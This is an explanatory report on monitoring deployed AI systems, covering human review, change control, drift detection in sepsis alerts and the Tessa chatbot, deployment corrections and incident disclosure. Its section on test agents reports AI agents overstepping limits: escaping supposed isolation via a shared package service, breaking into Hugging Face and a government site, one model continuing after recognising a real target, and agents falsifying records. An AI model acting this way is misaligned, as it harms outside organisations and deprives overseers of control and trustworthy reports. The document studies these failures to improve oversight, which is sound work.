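Two features of the change deserve particular concern. First, Meta recently told staff to switch from Google's Gemini model to its own, Muse Spark, for moderation, and results from one model do not show how the other performs. Second, the models learned from human reviewers' past decisions. As reviewers leave, Meta gets fewer new decisions to learn from, so its models may be slower to adapt to a concept shift. Layoffs, mainly among contractors, also make the change harder to reverse, since Meta can't restore human review quickly if the reviewers have gone.

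### When the system itself changes

A deployer that changes the system has to ask which of its evidence still applies. The invented appliance maker could use these rules:

| Change (invented) | What the maker repeats |
|---|---|
| A corrected page in a manual | The test questions that depend on that page |
| New wording in the system prompt | The whole test set, including requests the assistant should refuse |
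| A new confidence threshold | The measurement of risk and coverage, on fresh questions |
| A new version of the underlying model | The whole test set and a silent run, followed by a new count of clean replies |
| A new screen or a heavier workload for reviewers | The test with planted errors |

The last row is easy to forget because the model stays the same. But if the catch rate falls from 70% to 50%, the plan requires 60,000 clean replies instead of 43,000.

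The maker can follow such rules only if it knows that something has changed. *Statement 35* tells agencies to understand what happens when a model updates automatically or keeps learning from live data, and their options for switching this off. Otherwise, a count of clean replies or a silent run may cover several versions of the model without the maker knowing.

US medical device regulation has a formal version of this. Since the end of 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve certain changes to a device in advance. Under the agency's December 2024 guidance, a predetermined change control plan for AI software has three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

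Suppose the manufacturer of a program that reads photographs of the retina wants to add a second camera. In its plan, it could promise to photograph 500 patients with both cameras and to release the update only if the share of diseased eyes the program finds with the new camera is no more than a stated margin below the share it finds with the old one. If the program misses that target, the manufacturer can't lower the target and release the update under the same plan. It also can't use the plan to extend the program to another disease. Such a plan saves time only on changes that the manufacturer can foresee.

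### The cost of waiting

Reviewing a system's work and delaying its wider use both have drawbacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that stricter controls caused OpenAI significant costs and research delays, and that its monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing used by the work being monitored. Delay can also make people less safe. If Waymo's cars really do cause 85% fewer serious injuries on city streets than human drivers, more people are injured each month that the cars stay out of a city. Reviewers also become less useful as the system improves, because people who rarely see an error pay less attention.

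There is pressure to stop review early, mostly because the savings are certain and visible, while the errors reviewers would have caught are uncertain and unseen. Meta's change could save billions a year, according to the Financial Times, though the company disputes that cost is the reason. Uber halved the crew of its test cars a few months before the fatal crash in Arizona. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has yet ruled on that claim, but the same incentive exists in any organisation where one manager both pays for the reviewers and decides whether they are still needed. The appliance maker could give that decision to whoever is accountable for injuries to customers.

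In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers, itself included, should have to document safety before continuing any major frontier training run. It eventually wants developers to produce safety cases, the structured, evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, though it concedes that such rigour is difficult for AI. For a support assistant, a page with the count, the catch rate and the name of the person who approved the wider context or reduced review would be enough.

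The maker should also finish the count while reviewers are still reading every reply, because the evidence arrives much sooner. Full review of 43,000 replies takes about three weeks and 1,075 hours. Collecting the same evidence from a random sample of 100 replies a day takes 430 days. A serious error that occurs once in 1,000 replies would turn up about every two weeks in that sample, compared with more than once a day under full review. After the count, the maker should release the safest topics from review first and keep human review for leaks, shocks and overheating, where even one error in 10,000 may be too many.

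## Recognising that a system has left its context, and responding

A system can leave its intended context without anyone deciding to widen that context. The world can change, a supplier can alter the product, users can find new purposes for it, or the limits can turn out to be weaker than the developer believed. The people responsible often take weeks to notice, even when a simple count or test would have shown the problem sooner.

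### Sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic

In early 2020, nurses at the University of Michigan complained that Epic's sepsis model, which later did poorly in the university's own test, was producing too many alerts. The university switched the alerts off in April, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Wong, Cao and colleagues later counted the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021).

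| Week, counted from the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Alerts as a share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eight weeks before | 10,001–10,364 | 863–983 | 9–10% |
| First | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Second | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Third | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Fourth | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Sixth | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but that explains only part of the increase. Three weeks before the first case, the model produced 953 alerts a day. Even if all of those had come from the kind of patients who remained, they would have amounted to 14% of the 6,634 patients in the fourth week, when the actual share was 21%. The additional 410 alerts a day in the fourth week probably came largely from patients with COVID-19.

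By the second week, the share of patients with an alert had already passed its earlier maximum. The number of alerts, 911, was still within its earlier range, so a hospital that watched only the number would have seen nothing unusual. A rule to investigate any week with a share above 10% would have prompted a check at least a week before Michigan's pause. However, these figures are pooled, and the share varied more at small hospitals, which would need a wider limit to avoid false alarms.

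Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were correct. Many may have been, since more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed intensive care or died. But hospitals had designed their response to an alert around bacterial sepsis, so even a correct alert could lead staff to respond wrongly. Michigan therefore had good reason to stop the alerts before anyone knew how accurate they were.

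### Tessa, a chatbot that its supplier changed

The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) offered a chatbot called Tessa. Psychologists had designed it as a rule-based program that could send only replies people had written in advance. They tested it in a randomised trial, published in 2022, of 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. The women who used it became less concerned about their weight and shape than those in the control group.

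In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, posted on Instagram that Tessa had advised her to count calories, weigh herself weekly and eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. NEDA took the chatbot offline on 30 May. Cass, the company that ran Tessa, had added generative functions that let the chatbot compose new replies. According to NPR, NEDA said it had neither known of nor approved the change, while Cass said NEDA's contract covered it.

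Whoever was right about the contract, the trial had tested a different program from the one deployed. NEDA could have required notice of every change and repeated the tests after each one, including obvious questions about losing weight. More simply, since the tested program could send only prewritten replies, a script could have compared every outgoing reply with the approved list and blocked any that wasn't on it.

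### General chatbots as medical advisers

Users can change a product's purpose without changing the product itself, as drivers did when they used Autopilot on unsuitable roads. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested whether two general models, GPT-4 and Llama 3, would act as medical devices. US law exempts some clinical decision software from device regulation if it meets certain conditions, one of which is that a clinician can check the basis of its recommendations. The researchers instructed the models to stay within these conditions, but both still gave device-like advice in a range of situations, including emergencies.

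A developer that doesn't market its chatbot for medicine can stay outside device regulation even while many people use it for medicine, because the FDA looks mainly at what a maker claims. Weissman and colleagues showed what the models would produce, but not whether those outputs helped or harmed patients.

Bean and colleagues (2025) tested models in conditions closer to real use in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. When the models received the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. Some left out important details, and others overlooked a correct suggestion. Tests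 with simulated patients did not predict this gap.

OpenAI has responded partly by testing for this use. In 2025 it published HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with marking criteria written by 262 physicians. In January 2026 it said that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health, and it launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space for such questions. It also said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but that statement makes little difference to a user who describes chest pain.

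A developer can notice this kind of change before anyone else because it has the conversations. It can regularly sort a sample of them by topic and compare each topic's share with its share in the tests. If a topic is common in use but rare in the tests, the developer has to test the model on it with real users or make the model decline it.

### Test agents that reached real systems

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic found that agents in internal tests had broken into other organisations' computers. The boundaries the developers had relied on failed to contain the agents.

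OpenAI believed that agents in its cybersecurity tests could not reach the internet or one another, but they shared an internal service that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training runs began using this service as a message board in May and had reached the internet through it by 26 May. An internal team noticed both at about that time. OpenAI's technical report on the incident adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and recognised the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

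The agents' activity brought the service down on 4 July. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, but the leaders of the incident response did not yet understand that agents had been communicating. From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack.

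Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until 20 July, after another internal alert.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. People had seen the activity in May and again in June, so more monitoring alone would not have solved this. OpenAI needed a rule that any internet contact from a supposedly isolated test stops that test until someone has explained the contact. It could also have given fewer agents a reason to look for a way out by removing impossible tasks, or by letting agents report that a task could not be done. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved.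 Some of these 198 were impossible, and together they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompt described the setting to its models as a simulation without internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. The models found real systems and attacked them as part of the exercise.

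Claude Opus 4.7 continued after it recognised that its target was real. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real but convinced itself otherwise, while an unreleased research model concluded that the target was real and stopped. Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, though it says that Mythos 5 fell short of ideal behaviour. Three incidents are too few to show whether newer models are generally more careful.

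The earliest incidents took place in April. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and had found all three incidents by the next day. The two affected organisations it reached had noticed nothing. Before the tests began, someone could have checked for internet access by trying to open an outside website from one of the machines. Random checks afterwards would probably have missed the incidents, because they involved only six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including one of the six. An automatic search of every log for contact with an outside address would have worked much better.

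In the Australian case, the agent was allowed online. OpenAI had asked it to find information about public spending on medicines, and it got around restrictions on a government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, the breach happened on 18 June and OpenAI discovered it on 11 August. OpenAI notified the responsible agency on 10 September by writing to a public mailbox. It said the delay was due to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The agent saw non-public statistics and file names, but OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

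The government had not detected the breach either, and its investigation will examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI could have logged every refusal from an outside website and paused any agent that kept trying afterwards.

| Case | What the developer relied on | From break-in to recognition | From recognition to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
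| Hugging Face | Agents could not reach the internet | 9 days | Same day |
| Anthropic's tests | The machines were offline | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | 3 days |
| Medicare statistics | The agent would respect a website's restrictions | 54 days | 30 days |

### Measures that trigger action

To notice such changes, a deployer has to continue logging after the launch period and keep the logs searchable. For an agent, the logs should also include the tools it used and every outside system it contacted. Poursoltan and colleagues recommend that hospitals whose systems act without prior review also track missed or late handovers, how long staff take to correct an error, and how much follow-up work staff still have to do.

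The easiest measure is the share of inputs in each category. The invented appliance maker expects 5% of its 2,000 daily questions to be about discontinued machines. Even if the true share stays at 5%, the daily figure will vary, with a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 2,000), or about 0.5 percentage points. The maker could investigate whenever the share is more than three standard errors from 5%, so below 3.5% or above 6.5%. Chance alone would trigger an investigation about once a year, or about 20 times a year if the maker tracked 20 categories.

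An unusual share may still be harmless, so the maker also needs to know what it does to accuracy. The assistant was wrong on 5% of questions about current machines and 40% of those about discontinued ones before launch. If s is the share about discontinued machines, then

expected error rate = 5% + 35% × s

At the expected share, this gives 6.75%. If the maker will tolerate 8%, it has to act once s passes 3/35, or 8.6%. It would therefore investigate when s reaches 6.5% and start sending these questions to employees when s reaches 8.6%. At the real share of 30%, s would pass both limits on the first day.

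A concept shift can be detected only by checking the answers. If a longer warranty makes 40 replies a day wrong, as in the earlier example, the error rate rises from 3% to 5%. Technicians who check 100 random replies a day and catch every error would find about 35 a week instead of 21. An alarm set three standard errors above 21 would have only about an even chance of going off in the first week. But if the technicians sort the errors by topic, they would find about 14 extra mistakes about warranties. If they had previously found one or two a week, the increase would be obvious without a statistical test.

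A change in these figures does not prove that the model has become worse. Warnings can prevent the outcomes they predict, and Poursoltan and colleagues also point to changes in how staff work and in the mix of patients. If a delay could hurt people, the deployer can restrict the system while it investigates the cause.

### From narrowing the scope to shutting down

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, set out what a developer can do when a released model turns out to be dangerous. They wrote about catastrophic risks from the most capable models, but their five kinds of correction also suit an ordinary product. The appliance maker could prepare them as follows:

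| Correction | Trigger (invented) | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | One account tries 200 times to obtain a refund | Block the account |
| Limit frequency | Customers wait more than a day for an employee's answer | Cap the number of messages per customer |
| Restrict capabilities | A serious error on a topic released from review | Hold all replies on that topic for review again |
| Restrict uses | Five wrong warranty answers in a week's sample | Send warranty questions to employees |
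| Shut down | Dangerous replies on several topics, with no known cause | Switch the assistant off |

O'Brien and colleagues recommend low thresholds for mild responses and high ones for drastic responses. With too many false alarms, staff would learn to ignore them, or the system would be shut down needlessly. Software should act by itself where people would be too slow, but people also need to be able to act when no threshold has been reached. The researchers cite Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can pull a cord to pause production.

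They also want the developer to decide in advance who has authority to act. In one of their invented scenarios, a model starts giving unrelated answers at night. Once users have marked 3% of responses as unsatisfactory, software cuts off all but essential customers. The head of the night shift then shuts the model down while the chief executive is asleep. At OpenAI on 27 June, by contrast, staff on duty had to judge for themselves whether unfamiliar behaviour justified stopping a test.

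After containing the problem, the developer has to fix the cause, test the fix and decide whether to restore the service. Containment can be incomplete. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff had reported all work with the affected family of models as shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July they shut down another version that they had identified only afterwards. A deployer therefore needs a current list of every place its system runs, including test copies and other products that depend on it.

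### When people depend on the system

A system gets harder to withdraw the longer it is in use. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after 16 hours, and that Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model for science, after three days. Hardly anyone had built anything on either model by then. Once other products rely on a model, shutting it down can break them, and in some industries the interruption itself could lead to deaths. The developer also loses money and may lose customers to competitors that leave similar models running.

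Michigan could stop its sepsis alerts relatively easily because nurses and doctors could still look for sepsis themselves. NEDA had less to fall back on when it withdrew its chatbot, Tessa, because it had already announced that it would close its telephone helpline. NEDA said it had never meant Tessa to replace the helpline, but people looking for help would soon have neither.

O'Brien and colleagues want developers and their customers to agree on a fallback in advance, which could be an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. Contracts should allow the developer to restrict the model in an emergency, so that it isn't under pressure to restore a dangerous model to meet a guarantee of uninterrupted service. The developer might also keep the service running for a few essential customers. That is reasonable if the danger comes from misuse by others, but not if the model's answers have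 become unreliable for everyone.

A fallback also costs money while nobody is using it. If the appliance maker's employees need six minutes per question, answering all 2,000 a day takes 200 hours of work, or about 28 people, four times the staff it needs for full review. The maker is unlikely to keep 28 people waiting for a failure. It could instead plan to answer questions about leaks, shocks and overheating immediately, and tell other customers that they will have to wait. If it can't afford even that, it should limit how much customers depend on the assistant. O'Brien and colleagues similarly warn that for some critical uses, restricting AI from the start may be safer than relying on a fallback.

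### What incident reports leave out

Public accounts of an incident depend heavily on what the company chooses to disclose. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 detailed records of agents' actions and reasoning, but OpenAI limited the period they examined to 26 June to 13 July. The investigation also excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's detection and response, so the investigators could not assess why the June alert did not stop the tests.

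OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR said that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. It also acknowledged that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators had influenced some of its decisions about the text. The records had gaps, and agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of those METR evaluated. METR had so many records to analyse that it had to leave much of the work to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable.

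In a September letter to OpenAI, the Office of US Representative Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released the logs he had requested. Companies have reasons to withhold some records. Anthropic promised to publish one transcript within a week but said it could not yet release more, to protect the organisations its models had attacked. A company could still publish dates and counts without exposing anyone's systems.

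The number of known incidents is also a minimum. Anthropic found its three only because it searched old logs after another company's disclosure. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed a separate incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki, only after Reuters reported it. OpenAI argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such events, and did not say when it had learned of this one. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the company was slow to detect the problem or slow to report it, and these faults need different remedies.

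According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that independent investigators establish which models were involved, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active, then look for the cause and judge whether the planned repairs would remove it. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. The most useful of these facts for a deployer with a similar system would be when someone could first have noticed the problem, when someone did, and when anyone acted on it.
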